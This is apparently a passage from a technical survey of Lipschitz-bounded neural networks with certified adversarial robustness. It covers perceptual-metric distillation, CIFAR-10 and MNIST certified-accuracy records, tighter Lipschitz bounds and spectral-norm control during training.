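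Ghazanfari and colleagues then fine-tuned the student on NIGHT, with the projection in place and a hinge loss on how much closer the correct variation was to the reference image than the other variation. DreamSim had used a margin of 0.05, but the student needed a larger one to get useful certificates, so they tried 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5. They also repeated the procedure with DINO and OpenCLIP each as the sole teacher.

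| Teacher | Hinge margin | Natural score | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 0.2 | 84.76% | 64.14% | 34.76% | 10.53% |
| DINO | 0.4 | 84.65% | 65.19% | 40.51% | 18.04% |
| DINO | 0.5 | 81.96% | 66.28% | 44.63% | 22.49% |
| OpenCLIP | 0.2 | 83.33% | 61.18% | 34.87% | 13.60% |
| OpenCLIP | 0.4 | 80.59% | 63.27% | 42.32% | 21.71% |
| OpenCLIP | 0.5 | 81.30% | 64.80% | 45.12% | 25.38% |
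| DreamSim | 0.2 | 85.58% | 62.88% | 35.36% | 11.18% |
| DreamSim | 0.4 | 83.33% | 65.40% | 43.69% | 21.11% |
| DreamSim | 0.5 | 82.89% | 66.39% | 44.90% | 23.46% |

The natural score is the score on unperturbed images. DreamSim's students score 10.6 to 13.3 points below their teacher on this measure, but they have certificates, which the teacher lacks. A larger hinge margin usually lowers the natural score and always raises the certified scores in this table. With DreamSim as teacher, raising the margin from 0.2 to 0.5 lowers the natural score by 2.7 points and doubles the certified score at 108/255.

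A metric that always picked the same side would have a certified score of about 50% at every radius if each side were correct equally often, because no perturbation could change its answers. Every student scores below that level at 72/255 and 108/255, and well above it at 36/255.

#### Scores under attack

Ghazanfari and colleagues also attacked teacher and student with APGD, a strong gradient-based attack limited in $\ell_2$ distance. They give the student's hinge margin as 0.5, but its natural score in this comparison matches that of the model with a margin of 0.2.

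| Metric | Natural | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.16% | 46.27% | 16.66% | 0.93% | 0.93% |
| LipSim | 85.58% | 82.89% | 79.82% | 72.20% | 61.84% |

The student scores 82.89% under attack at a radius of 0.5, but its certified score at the smaller radius of 108/255 (0.424) is 11.18%. Either the certificates miss most of the student's robustness or the attack misses many successful perturbations. The choice of attack made a large difference in another of the paper's tests, where each pixel value could change by up to 0.03. The student scored 75.27% under a simpler gradient attack and 15.19% under APGD.

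Outside the triplet test, the constraint guarantees that a perturbation changes the student's distance between two images by no more than the perturbation's length. Ghazanfari and colleagues applied perturbations of length up to 1 to 500 ImageNet images and measured the distance from each original to its perturbed copy. The distance averaged about 0.6 with DreamSim, as large as the distance between images that look quite different. It stayed close to zero with LipSim, far below the guaranteed limit of 1.

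#### What the teacher contributed

*LipSim* includes no student trained without a teacher, such as the same network trained on ImageNet labels and then fine-tuned on NIGHT, so we can't tell how much of the natural score came from distillation. Teacher quality seems to matter little among the teachers tested. At a hinge margin of 0.5, replacing DreamSim with one of the others lowers the natural score by 0.9 to 1.6 points. Ghazanfari and colleagues conclude that DreamSim gives the best certified scores, but it does so in only four of the nine comparisons in the table. OpenCLIP is best in another four, including all three at 108/255, and the paper reports no repeated runs to show whether such small differences are reliable.

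Some of the students' ability carries over to BAPPS, a similar test whose variations are artificial distortions of the reference image. Without further training, the students scored between 73.47% and 74.31%, compared with DreamSim's 78.47%. Their certified scores at 36/255 were 30% to 32%, less than half the level on NIGHT.

*LipSim* comes closest to image classification in a test on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. It classified each test image using the labels of the ten nearest training images, with distances measured by either DreamSim or the student. Accuracy was 99.03% with DreamSim's embeddings and 85.32% with the student's. There was no control trained on labels alone, so it is unclear whether the gap of almost 14 points would have been larger without distillation.

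## The accuracy gap on MNIST and CIFAR-10 as models and data grew, 2023 to 2026

The best certified accuracy of Lipschitz-bounded networks on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255 rose from about 63% in 2021 to 81.7% in 2026. Clean accuracy rose from about 76% to 92.7%, within a few points of an ordinary network's accuracy. Over the same years, the networks grew to hundreds of millions of parameters, and researchers began adding millions of generated images to the 50,000 real ones. Headline results therefore reflect larger networks, more computing time and more data as well as new methods.

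### CIFAR-10 records since 2023

Four networks raised the record in turn. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2023) introduced LiResNet, which has a new kind of skip connection. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (Hu, Leino and colleagues, 2023) added large dense layers to LiResNet and made heavier use of generated images. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced BRONet, which has orthogonal convolutions built from reflections. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled up a network with no convolutions in its main blocks. No later result appears to beat LipNeXt's, although a newer one may exist.

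The last three columns give certified accuracy. "Recipe" stands for the enlarged LiResNet, and its row without generated images comes from Lai and colleagues.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 49 million | no | 81.3% | 66.9% | – | – |
| Recipe | 83 million | no | 81.0% | 69.8% | 56.3% | 42.9% |
| BRONet | 68 million | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
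| LipNeXt | 64 million | no | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| LiResNet | 49 million | yes | 82.1% | 70.1% | – | – |
| Recipe | 83 million | yes | 87.0% | 78.1% | 66.6% | 53.5% |
| BRONet | 68 million | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

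For comparison, a simple ordinary network in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* reached 94% clean accuracy, and Singla and Feizi's ResNet-18 reached 95.10%. Without generated images, the bounded networks with fewer than 100 million parameters are about 13 points behind these two, and the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt is about 10 points behind. The largest LipNeXt, which was also trained on generated images, is only 1 to 2.5 points behind. The clean-accuracy gap on CIFAR-10 has therefore nearly closed, but with a network that is very large for such small images. That network's certified accuracy is still 11 points below its clean accuracy at a radius of 36/255, and 37 points below at 108/255.

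The comparison with ordinary networks is not quite even, because the Recipe and LipNeXt results both depend indirectly on outside data. A diffusion model trained on the CIFAR-10 training set generated the extra images for Recipe. Hu and colleagues then scored the images' labels with a separate classifier, trained on 940 million outside photographs, and discarded the one-fifth of images with the least plausible labels. LipNeXt uses the same images.

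### Attack results and smoothed networks

Hu and colleagues also ran AutoAttack on the Recipe network. The fourth column below shows the share of images that the network classified correctly before the attack but misclassified after it. The last column shows the share of images that the network still classified correctly after the attack but that have no certificate.

| Radius | Certified | Attacked | Lost to the attack | Undecided |
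|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 78.1% | 82.3% | 4.7% | 4.2% |
| 72/255 | 66.6% | 76.4% | 10.6% | 9.8% |
| 108/255 | 53.5% | 69.6% | 17.4% | 16.1% |

At every radius, about half of the shortfall from clean accuracy is real vulnerability, which no tighter bound could remove. It is still unknown whether the other half is also real vulnerability. Hu and colleagues compared these attack results only with those of other Lipschitz-bounded networks, so the comparison doesn't show how the best adversarially trained networks would do at the same radii.

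The comparison with randomised smoothing covers methods published up to 2022. The strongest of these at small radii uses a diffusion model to remove the added noise before classifying the image. Each method could use different settings for different radii, so clean accuracy varies.

| Radius | Recipe clean | Recipe certified | Smoothing clean | Smoothing certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 87.0% | 69.5% | 91.2% | 79.3% |
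| 0.50 | 74.3% | 52.2% | 91.2% | 65.5% |
| 0.75 | 70.0% | 41.7% | 87.3% | 48.7% |
| 1.00 | 68.1% | 35.1% | 81.5% | 35.5% |

Randomized smoothing's certified accuracy was ten points higher than that of 1-Lipschitz networks at a radius of 0.25. The two were level at 1.00, where a different smoothed network certified 39.8% but had only 56.1% clean accuracy. LipNeXt, a 1-Lipschitz network, has probably narrowed the gap at 0.25 without closing it, since it certifies 68.6% at 72/255, or about 0.28. Smoothing typically allows about one false certificate in a thousand, and certifying an image at that level takes around 100,000 evaluations of the network.

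### MNIST at a radius of 1.58

None of the four record papers tested MNIST. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues, 2023) compared training methods on a small network with four convolutional and three fully connected layers. The paper's method, certified radius maximisation (CRM), adds a term to the loss that rewards larger certified radii. Local-Lip, an earlier method, bounds the network's slope only near each image. The third column gives accuracy under a projected gradient attack.

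| Training | Clean | Attacked | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.0% | 45.4% | 0.0% |
| GloRo | 92.9% | 68.9% | 50.1% |
| Local-Lip | 96.3% | 78.2% | 55.8% |
| CRM | 96.27% | 88.04% | 63.37% |

The CRM network lost less than three points of clean accuracy, but more than a third of the test images have no certificate. The loose bound is probably part of the reason, since 25% of the images withstood the attack but remain uncertified. The distances that Huster and colleagues measured suggest that the gap is not caused by the classes being too close together.

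CRM already uses a tighter bound than the product of layer norms. ReLU is half a linear function and half an absolute value:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \tfrac12 x+\tfrac12|x|.$$

For two layers with a ReLU between them, the linear halves merge into a single matrix, which gives the bound

$$\tfrac12\|W_1W_0\|_2+\tfrac12\|W_1\|_2\|W_0\|_2.$$

The new bound never exceeds the product bound. For the two layers in the first section that cancel each other out, the product bound is 4, the new bound is 2.5 and the true constant is 1. In the trained MNIST network, the average bound on the difference between two scores fell from 266 to 64. The product bound would have certified barely one per cent of the test images for the same network.

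MaxMin might improve these results further. On CIFAR-10 it raised Local-Lip's certified accuracy from 54.3% to 60.7%, but Fazlyab and colleagues list no MaxMin network for MNIST.

### Skip connections with a tight bound

Earlier certified networks gained little from depth, and skip connections did not help because the bound for $x+g(x)$ is $1+\mathrm{Lip}(g)$. LiResNet removes the activation from the branch, leaving a single convolution $W$:

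$$r(x) = x+Wx = (I+W)x.$$

The block is now one linear map, so power iteration can estimate its norm directly. That norm can be much smaller than the usual bound, $1+\|W\|$. If $I+W$ is a quarter turn, its norm is 1, but $W$ has norm $\sqrt2$, so the usual bound is 2.41 per block. For twelve such blocks, the usual bound is about 39,000, while the true Lipschitz constant is still 1. MaxMin activations between the blocks keep the network nonlinear.

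A linear block is no more expressive than a plain convolution, but it trains better because it starts close to the identity and passes the gradient on. Hu and colleagues compared three designs with 256 channels on CIFAR-10, all trained with a loss based on GloRo. The figures are certified accuracies at 36/255.

| Blocks | Plain convolutions | Usual residual blocks | Linear residual blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
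| 6 | 64.0% | 60.3% | 65.5% |
| 12 | 59.2% | 60.0% | 66.3% |
| 18 | training failed | 60.1% | 66.6% |

Networks built from linear blocks can be made deeper without harm, but tripling the depth added only about one point of accuracy. A LiResNet, which uses these blocks, needed only 5 million parameters to match the 78.5% clean and 64.4% certified accuracy of a convex potential network with 236 million.

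Hu and colleagues' efficient margin maximisation (EMMA) loss contributed little on CIFAR-10. GloRo pushes away only the strongest rival class at each step, and that class can change from one epoch to the next. EMMA acts on all rivals at once by adding a margin to each one's score. The margin corresponds to the target radius, or to the radius already certified against that rival if this is smaller. Compared with an earlier GloRo loss, EMMA raised LiResNet's certified accuracy from 66.2% to 66.3% on CIFAR-10, and from 28.8% to 30.3% on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

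### Dense layers, reflections and annealing

Since adding more blocks had stopped helping, the Recipe paper tried other ways to increase capacity. Each row of the table adds one change to the row above it.

| Change | Certified at 36/255 |
|---|---|
| LiResNet with generated images | 70.0% |
| Eight dense layers before the output | 73.4% |
| Orthogonal weights in the layer after the convolutions | 74.5% |
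| Orthogonal residual weights in the eight dense layers | 75.6% |
| Better and more numerous generated images | 78.1% |

In an ordinary network, large dense layers tend to cause overfitting. Hu and colleagues found that they help here because the Lipschitz bound keeps the function smooth. To make a weight matrix $V$ orthogonal, they factor $VV^\top$ into $LL^\top$, where $L$ has zeros above its diagonal, and use $L^{-1}V$. This matrix is orthogonal because

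$$(L^{-1}V)(L^{-1}V)^\top = L^{-1}LL^\top L^{-\top} = I.$$

An epoch took 32 seconds with this method, 38 with the Cayley transform and 51 with the matrix exponential. The matrix exponential gave the same certified accuracy as this method, and the Cayley transform gave one point less.

BRONet makes its convolutions orthogonal with a block reflector:

$$W = I-2V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top.$$

The matrix $V$ has fewer columns than rows. $W$ reverses the part of a vector that lies in the space spanned by those columns and leaves the rest alone, so it preserves length. With the single column $V = (1,1)^\top$, for example,

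$$W = \begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix},$$

which swaps two numbers and changes their signs. For a convolution, BRONet applies the formula separately at each Fourier frequency. It needs the inverse of only a small matrix and no iterative approximation. A single reflector cannot produce a general rotation, though two in succession can turn a plane by any angle.

The choice of layer matters less than the overall design. Lai and colleagues tested seven kinds of layer in the same design, adding generated images to the training data for every network. Certified accuracy at 36/255 ranged from 76.4% to 78.3%, and the best four, including GloRo's ordinary convolutions, were within 0.6 points of one another. The weakest method needed so much memory that its network had two main layers instead of twelve.

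Their logit annealing loss is a margin loss that fades for images that are already safe:

$$-T(1-p)^\beta\log p.$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the correct class after an offset is subtracted from that class's score and all the scores are divided by the temperature $T$. With $\beta = 2$, the extra factor is 0.25 for an image with $p = 0.5$ and 0.0025 for one with $p = 0.95$. In BRONet trained without generated images, the new loss raised clean accuracy by 0.6 points and certified accuracy at 36/255 by 0.4 points, but lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 by 0.5 points.

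Lai and colleagues justify the loss by arguing that Lipschitz networks are not complex enough to give every image a large margin. Their theorem does not establish this for CIFAR-10. It is informative only if a measure of complexity is well below 1, and their upper bound on that measure is the average norm of the images times $L/\tau$, where $L$ is the Lipschitz constant and $\tau$ is the margin. CIFAR-10 images have a typical norm of about 14 even after subtracting the mean, so the bound is far above 1 for a 1-Lipschitz network and realistic margins.

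### LipNeXt

The methods so far adjust free parameters and convert them into orthogonal weights at every step. LipNeXt stores an orthogonal matrix $X$ and updates it by small rotations:

$$X \leftarrow X\exp(A), \qquad A^\top = -A.$$

The training gradient and the learning rate determine $A$. Because a single step is small, a few terms of the exponential series suffice. Take a rotation by 0.01 radians in a plane, with

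$$A = \begin{pmatrix}0&0.01\\-0.01&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The approximation $I+A+\tfrac12A^2$ stretches vectors by about one part in 800 million. These errors accumulate over many steps, so LipNeXt resets every singular value to 1 at the end of each epoch. Skew orthogonal convolutions apply the same series to the full weights, which takes more terms.

LipNeXt also replaces convolutions with shifts. In each block, a quarter of the channels move by one pixel, split equally between up, down, left and right, and the rest stay in place. Shifting only rearranges numbers, so it preserves distances and takes almost no computation. Orthogonal matrices before and after the shift mix the channels.

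Hu and colleagues justify the shifts with a theorem about convolutions that treat each channel separately and wrap around the edges. Such a convolution preserves length only if its kernel has a single non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1, which makes it a shift. The theorem requires the kernel to be no wider than about half the image, a condition the paper omits. On a 3-by-3 image, for example, a kernel with one entry of 7/9 and eight of −2/9 also preserves length. Small kernels on feature maps of normal size meet the condition.

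Removing the shifts lowered certified accuracy at 36/255 from 73.2% to 53.6%, and shifting every channel gave 67.4%. The other choices mattered much less. Leaving out the reset at the end of each epoch lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. The network's activation takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels, and replacing it with MaxMin lowered accuracy by 0.5 points.

LipNeXt's main advantage is that it scales, but size alone did not improve certified accuracy at every radius. Without generated images, increasing the model from 64 to 256 million parameters raised clean accuracy by 3.5 points and certified accuracy at 36/255 by 2 points, but lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 by 2.6 points. Hu and colleagues report that still larger networks gained clean accuracy but lost certified accuracy, which they attribute to overfitting on a small dataset. With generated images, increasing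 the model from 256 to 512 million parameters improved all four figures.

### Seven layers with equal training time

Record results don't show which layer is best for a given amount of computing. *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (Prach, Brau and colleagues, 2024) tested seven kinds of layer with the same architecture and loss. Each network trained for 24 hours on one A100 GPU, after 16 trial runs to choose its learning rate and weight decay. The networks came in four sizes, from 1.5 million to 100 million parameters. The table gives the CIFAR-10 result for the size with the highest certified accuracy.

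| Layer | Size | Clean | Certified at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skew orthogonal (SOC) | medium | 76.9% | 66.3% |
| Convex potential (CPL) | large | 76.8% | 65.2% |
| Layer-wise orthogonal training (LOT) | small | 76.6% | 64.6% |
| SDP-based (SLL) | medium | 75.3% | 62.8% |
| Almost orthogonal (AOL) | large | 73.7% | 61.5% |
| BCOP | large | 74.6% | 61.5% |
| Cayley | small | 74.2% | 61.1% |

LOT makes a matrix $V$ orthogonal by multiplying it by the inverse square root of $V^\top V$. Its large version did not fit into 80 gigabytes of memory.

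The best and worst layers differ by about five points, so the choice of layer matters when time is fixed. Exact orthogonality did not decide the ranking, since CPL came second without enforcing it and two exactly orthogonal methods came last. Prach and colleagues noticed that layers with a built-in skip connection (SOC, CPL and SLL) generally did well, as did layers initialized as the identity. They recommend CPL overall because it is nearly as accurate as SOC and takes much less compute.

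Larger networks often did worse than medium ones because they completed fewer passes through the data in 24 hours. Part of the advantage of very large networks in other papers therefore comes from longer training. The study predates BRONet and LipNeXt and leaves out LiResNet, so it doesn't show how much of the record results is due to method and how much to computing time.

### Whether the networks are too small

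Lack of capacity was a leading explanation for the gap when LiResNet appeared. Hu and colleagues cited a law that Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved in 2021. Suppose a network with $p$ parameters fits $n$ noisy examples of dimension $d$ more closely than the noise should allow. Under assumptions about the data and the size of the weights, and ignoring constants and logarithms, its Lipschitz constant is then at least about

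$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

A smooth fit with a constant near 1 therefore needs about $nd$ parameters, whereas $n$ can be enough for a fit of any kind. For CIFAR-10,

$$nd = 50{,}000\times3{,}072 \approx 154\text{ million}.$$

LiResNet, Recipe and BRONet have fewer than 154 million parameters, and the two larger LipNeXt networks have more. But the law requires far fewer parameters for the certificates in the tables. It assumes inputs of length about 1, so a Lipschitz constant near 1 means robustness to changes comparable in size to the image itself. The radius of 36/255 is only about a hundredth of the length of a typical centred CIFAR-10 image, so a much steeper function would be smooth enough. The law also covers only fitting the training examples, not accuracy on new images.

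Experiments show that 1-Lipschitz networks have enough capacity to fit the training set, so the accuracy gap has another cause. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert trained two such networks on CIFAR-10 for 3,000 epochs without data augmentation, using a loss that required large margins. Both fitted the training images robustly, and one, a fully connected network with roughly 70 million weights, had certificates for almost all of them even at a radius of 1. Both did much worse on test images at every radius.

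The Recipe paper, by contrast, describes Lipschitz-bounded networks as unable to overfit even small datasets. Different training conditions probably explain the disagreement, because augmentation makes the training images harder to fit and robust overfitting takes many epochs. Prach and Lampert add that larger networks would become useful with much more data, which is consistent with LipNeXt's results.

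They also tested whether the architecture prevents good clean accuracy. With a loss that divided the scores by their standard deviation, a 1-Lipschitz network reached 93.2% clean accuracy but had no certificates at 36/255. A small change to that division gave the same architecture 76.8% clean and 61.7% certified accuracy, but no setting they tried did well on both measures.

### Whether there is too little data

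If a network can fit its training images robustly but fails on new ones, more images should help. Prach and Lampert use a constructed example to show how much data robustness can require. Each input has many features equal to 1 or −1, and the label is an arbitrary function of them. One more feature is tiny, but its sign always matches the label. An ordinary classifier can be perfectly accurate by using the tiny feature. An attacker can erase it, so a robust classifier has to learn the label of each combination of large features separately. With 17 large features there are 131,072 combinations. A training set of 50,000 covers at most 38% of them, and the classifier has to guess the rest, so its robust accuracy is at most about 69% on average.

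Prach and Lampert trained on subsets of CIFAR-10, using more epochs for smaller subsets so that every run took the same amount of computing. Each doubling of the training set added about five percentage points of certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. Longer training on the same images helped much less. With all 50,000 images, a convolutional network reached 93% certified accuracy on the training set and 62% on the test set. If the trend continued, reaching 90% on the test set would take about 2.4 million real images. The actual number is probably higher, because the curve flattened on MNIST as accuracy approached 100%.

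Generated images help less than real ones. BRONet's certified accuracy rose from 70.6% to 78.3% when Lai and colleagues added 4 million of them, making the training set 81 times larger. That is more than six doublings, so each doubling added only about 1.2 points on average. The same flattening presumably explains part of the difference. The generator also learned from the original 50,000 training images, so it can add variety but little new information.

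The ratio of generated to real images also matters. The Recipe network reached 69.2% certified accuracy when trained on real images alone and 75.4% on generated images alone. The best mixture, three generated images for each real one, gave 78.1%. Hu and colleagues suggest that generated images help because they are easier to classify. A Lipschitz-bounded network uses much of its capacity on outliers and images near the boundary, and adding easy images reduces their share.

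Prach and Lampert also looked in real images for a counterpart to the tiny feature. Before training, they removed some of the images' principal components, which are the perpendicular directions along which the images vary most.

| Components kept | Share of variance | Ordinary network, clean | 1-Lipschitz network, certified at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,072 | 100% | 94% | 62% |
| First 512 | 98% | 91% | 61% |
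| All except the first 512 | 2% | 85% | 9% |
| First 16 and all after 512 | 74% | 86% | 35% |

An ordinary network can reach 85% accuracy using only the weak directions, but a robust network can hardly use the information in them because small perturbations erase it. This is not the main reason ordinary networks are more accurate, since one still reached 91% without the weak directions. Most of the information it needs is therefore also in the strong directions, where the 1-Lipschitz network certified only 61%.

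## Newer spectral-norm control and the soundness of its certificates, 2025 to 2026

An upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant can be too loose to certify much, or too low to be valid if the computation is faulty. Work from 2025 and 2026 addressed both problems, by training networks whose product bound is close to the true constant and by checking whether computed bounds are valid.

### How the product bound becomes loose

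Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example in a paper first titled *Lipschitz verification of neural networks through training* and later renamed *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*. Two ReLU units follow each other:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(1000x), \qquad z = \mathrm{ReLU}(-1000y).$$

Both weights have size 1,000, so the product bound is one million. But $y$ is never negative, so $-1000y$ is never positive and $z$ is always 0, which makes the true Lipschitz constant 0.

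Offsets can cause a similar cancellation. Suppose a network adds up 100 ReLU units, each with an input weight of 1, and their output weights alternate between −1 and 1. Both weight matrices have a norm of 10, so the product bound is 100. If all the offsets are equal, the units cancel in pairs and the output never changes. If the offsets alternate between 1 and −1, the slope's magnitude reaches 50. The weights are the same in both cases, so a method that ignores the offsets can't give the first network a bound below 50.

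The third cause is an uneven division of work between neighbouring layers. For any positive $c$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(cx) = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. Dividing all the weights and the offset that feed a unit by $c$ and multiplying its outgoing weights by $c$ therefore leaves the network's function unchanged, although the layer norms may change. Take

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix}100&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix}0.01&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},$$

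with ReLU between them. The norms are 100 and 1, so the product bound is 100. Rescaling the first unit by $c = 100$ turns both matrices into the identity, and the bound falls to 1, the true constant. Rescaling in the other direction can make the bound of any ReLU network as large as one likes.

### Semidefinite bounds

Computing the exact constant is NP-hard, as Xu and Sivaranjani (2025) note in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*. The usual way to get a tighter upper bound is semidefinite programming, which optimises over matrices that have no negative eigenvalues. If a ReLU's input changes by $\Delta v$ and its output by $\Delta z$, then

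$$\Delta z\,(\Delta v-\Delta z) \ge 0,$$

because the slope lies between 0 and 1. LipSDP, a method from 2019, gives each unit's inequality a non-negative weight and searches for the weights that prove the smallest Lipschitz constant. Its cost rises steeply with depth. Xu and Sivaranjani's ECLipsE splits the calculation into one small problem per layer, so the cost grows only in proportion to the number of layers.

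ECLipsE passes a matrix from each layer to the next, whereas the product bound passes only a single number. In the example with $W_1$ and $W_2$, this matrix shows that the first layer stretches one direction by 100 and the other by 1. The second layer shrinks the direction that the first one stretched, so the final bound is 1 without any rescaling. For the two consecutive ReLU units, the method still gives one million, because it allows each unit any slope from 0 to 1. Xu and Sivaranjani narrow these ranges by considering only inputs near a given point, which requires a separate calculation for each region.

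Kuang and colleagues measured the gain from these refinements on a ReLU network trained on MNIST, with two hidden layers of 100 units and at least 97% test accuracy.

| Method | Upper bound on the Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|
| Product bound | 26.78 |
| Product bound after rescaling the hidden units | 21.94 |
| Semidefinite programming (ECLipsE) | 17.88 |

Rescaling alone closed more than half the gap to the semidefinite bound, and it required optimising only 200 numbers, one per hidden unit. On this small network, the semidefinite bound certifies a radius 1.5 times as large as the product bound does for the same margin, but takes more computation to find. The true Lipschitz constant may be lower still.

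### Training against the product bound

Kuang and colleagues argue for training the network so that the easily computed product bound becomes accurate, instead of looking for a better bound afterwards. They start with a stack of square matrices that must multiply to the identity, so the true Lipschitz constant is 1. They prove that the product of the norms equals 1 only if each matrix is a multiple of an orthogonal one. The pair $W_1$, $W_2$ without the ReLU is a factorisation that fails this condition. A penalty on the product bound pushes such a pair towards a balanced factorisation, and the overall function need not change. Nonlinear networks usually have more weights than they need, so they may offer similar freedom. In Tsuzuku and colleagues' MNIST experiment, including the bound in the loss had already brought it within a factor of 1.42 of the steepest slope found.

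The first version of the paper reported a network with 98% accuracy on MNIST and a Lipschitz constant between 5.5 and 6. The lower bound came from a search for two inputs whose outputs differ as much as possible relative to the distance between the inputs. The experiments in the latest version instead compare how well different networks fit the data under the same Lipschitz bound.

The proposed activation turns each number $v$ into two:

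$$v \;\to\; \big(\lambda\cos(v/\lambda),\ \lambda\sin(v/\lambda)\big),$$

where training adjusts the positive scale $\lambda$. The two slopes are $-\sin(v/\lambda)$ and $\cos(v/\lambda)$. Their squares add up to 1, so the activation preserves the length of every small change, as MaxMin does. It also makes offsets before the activation unnecessary. With $\lambda = 1$, for instance,

$$\cos(v+b) = \cos b\,\cos v-\sin b\,\sin v,$$

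so the next layer can absorb the offset $b$ into its weights. This only rotates pairs of weights and leaves the layer's norm unchanged. The cancellations that depend on offsets alone can then no longer occur.

To reach a chosen bound $K^*$, Kuang and colleagues minimise the classification loss plus $\mu\hat K$, where $\hat K$ is the current product bound. Every 200 steps they update the penalty strength:

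$$\mu \leftarrow \mu\,\frac{\hat K}{K^*}.$$

If the bound is 30 and the target is 20, $\mu$ rises by half. $\mu$ stops changing only when the bound equals the target, so the user chooses a target for the bound and need not search for a penalty strength. The final bound can still exceed the target. One network ended with a bound of 77.60 for a target of 77.43, so a certificate has to use the final $\hat K$ rather than the target.

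The table shows training loss on MNIST, in millionths. Sandwich layers, by Ruigang Wang and Ian Manchester, satisfy the LipSDP condition by construction. The last two columns give the loss with the product bound and the adjustable penalty.

| Bound | Sandwich | AOL | CPL | SLL | ReLU with penalty | Cosine-sine with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 440 | 16,600 | 305 | 395 | 3,300 | 548 |
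| 21.5 | 9.85 | 2,100 | 12.5 | 26.4 | 83.9 | 8.97 |
| 46.4 | 0.802 | 82.8 | 3.60 | 6.74 | 0.928 | 0.207 |
| 100 | 0.0209 | 5.51 | 0.293 | 2.35 | 0.0152 | 0.0084 |

CPL had the lowest loss at the three smallest of the ten bounds tested, and the cosine-sine network had the lowest at the other seven. The plain ReLU network beat all four specialised layers at the three largest bounds, but at a bound of 10 its loss was eleven times CPL's. This fits the earlier finding that ReLU makes poor use of a tight constraint.

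These differences in loss matter less than they seem to. Test accuracy was between 98.05% and 98.79% for every method and bound. When one wrong class scores well above the other wrong classes, an image's loss is roughly $e^{-M}$, where $M$ is the margin. The 2.5-fold advantage over Sandwich at a bound of 100 therefore corresponds to an extra margin of about 0.9, or about 0.006 in certified radius. Kuang and colleagues report no certified accuracy. They also left MaxMin out of this comparison because it took too long to run.

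The second experiment did include MaxMin. It trained 1-Lipschitz autoencoders to compress and reconstruct MNIST images, and each network learned the norm used to measure distances. With 32 numbers per image, the cosine-sine network's mean squared error was 0.0133. MaxMin's was 0.0172, the same as principal component analysis, a purely linear method. The new activation worked better under the Lipschitz constraint in this task, but reconstruction depends on preserving the image, so the result provides little evidence about classification margins.

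### Muon and spectral capping

Another way to control the norms starts with the optimiser. An ordinary optimiser such as AdamW can change a layer's spectral norm by an unknown amount at each step. Muon, a newer optimiser, makes the singular values of each update roughly equal, so the update's norm is at most the learning rate $\eta$. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, use this property to turn ordinary weight decay into a strict limit. Weight decay of strength $\lambda$ multiplies the weights by $1-\eta\lambda$ before the update. If the norm was at most $1/\lambda$, it is afterwards at most

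$$(1-\eta\lambda)\frac1\lambda+\eta = \frac1\lambda.$$

A decay strength of 0.1, for example, keeps the norm at or below 10 throughout training. With AdamW there is no such guarantee.

Weight decay and spectral normalisation scale all singular values together, whereas Newhouse and colleagues' spectral soft cap acts mainly on the large ones. It applies two polynomials in succession to every singular value $s$:

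$$s \to s-\alpha s^3, \qquad\text{then}\qquad s \to s+\alpha s^3.$$

As in Björck's method, matrix products such as $WW^\top W$ do this without computing the singular values. The cubic terms cancel, and the largest remaining term is $-3\alpha^2s^5$, which is tiny for small $s$. For the example matrix of the earlier sections, with singular values 1.342 and 0.447, $\alpha = 0.1$ reduces the larger value by 8%, to 1.233, and the smaller by about 0.1%, so it still rounds to 0.447. At each step, the method uses the smallest $\alpha$ that offsets the largest increase in the norm that a Muon update could cause, which keeps the norm below a chosen maximum.

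A variant called the hard cap approximates $\min(s, s_{\max})$ more closely, but its errors can build up late in training. For AdamW, Newhouse and colleagues propose the "spectral hammer", which sets only the largest singular value to $s_{\max}$. It doesn't guarantee that every singular value stays within $s_{\max}$, because one update can push several above it.

In a sweep of 1,600 small fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, Muon reached lower losses at lower Lipschitz bounds than AdamW. Newhouse and colleagues then attacked a network trained with Muon and the soft cap, whose bound was 15.2, and one trained with AdamW and weight decay, whose bound was 7,618.8. Both had the same clean accuracy of about 45%. On 2,000 test images, the Muon network kept more of its accuracy as the $\ell_2$ radius of the attack grew, and its confidence fell more gradually.

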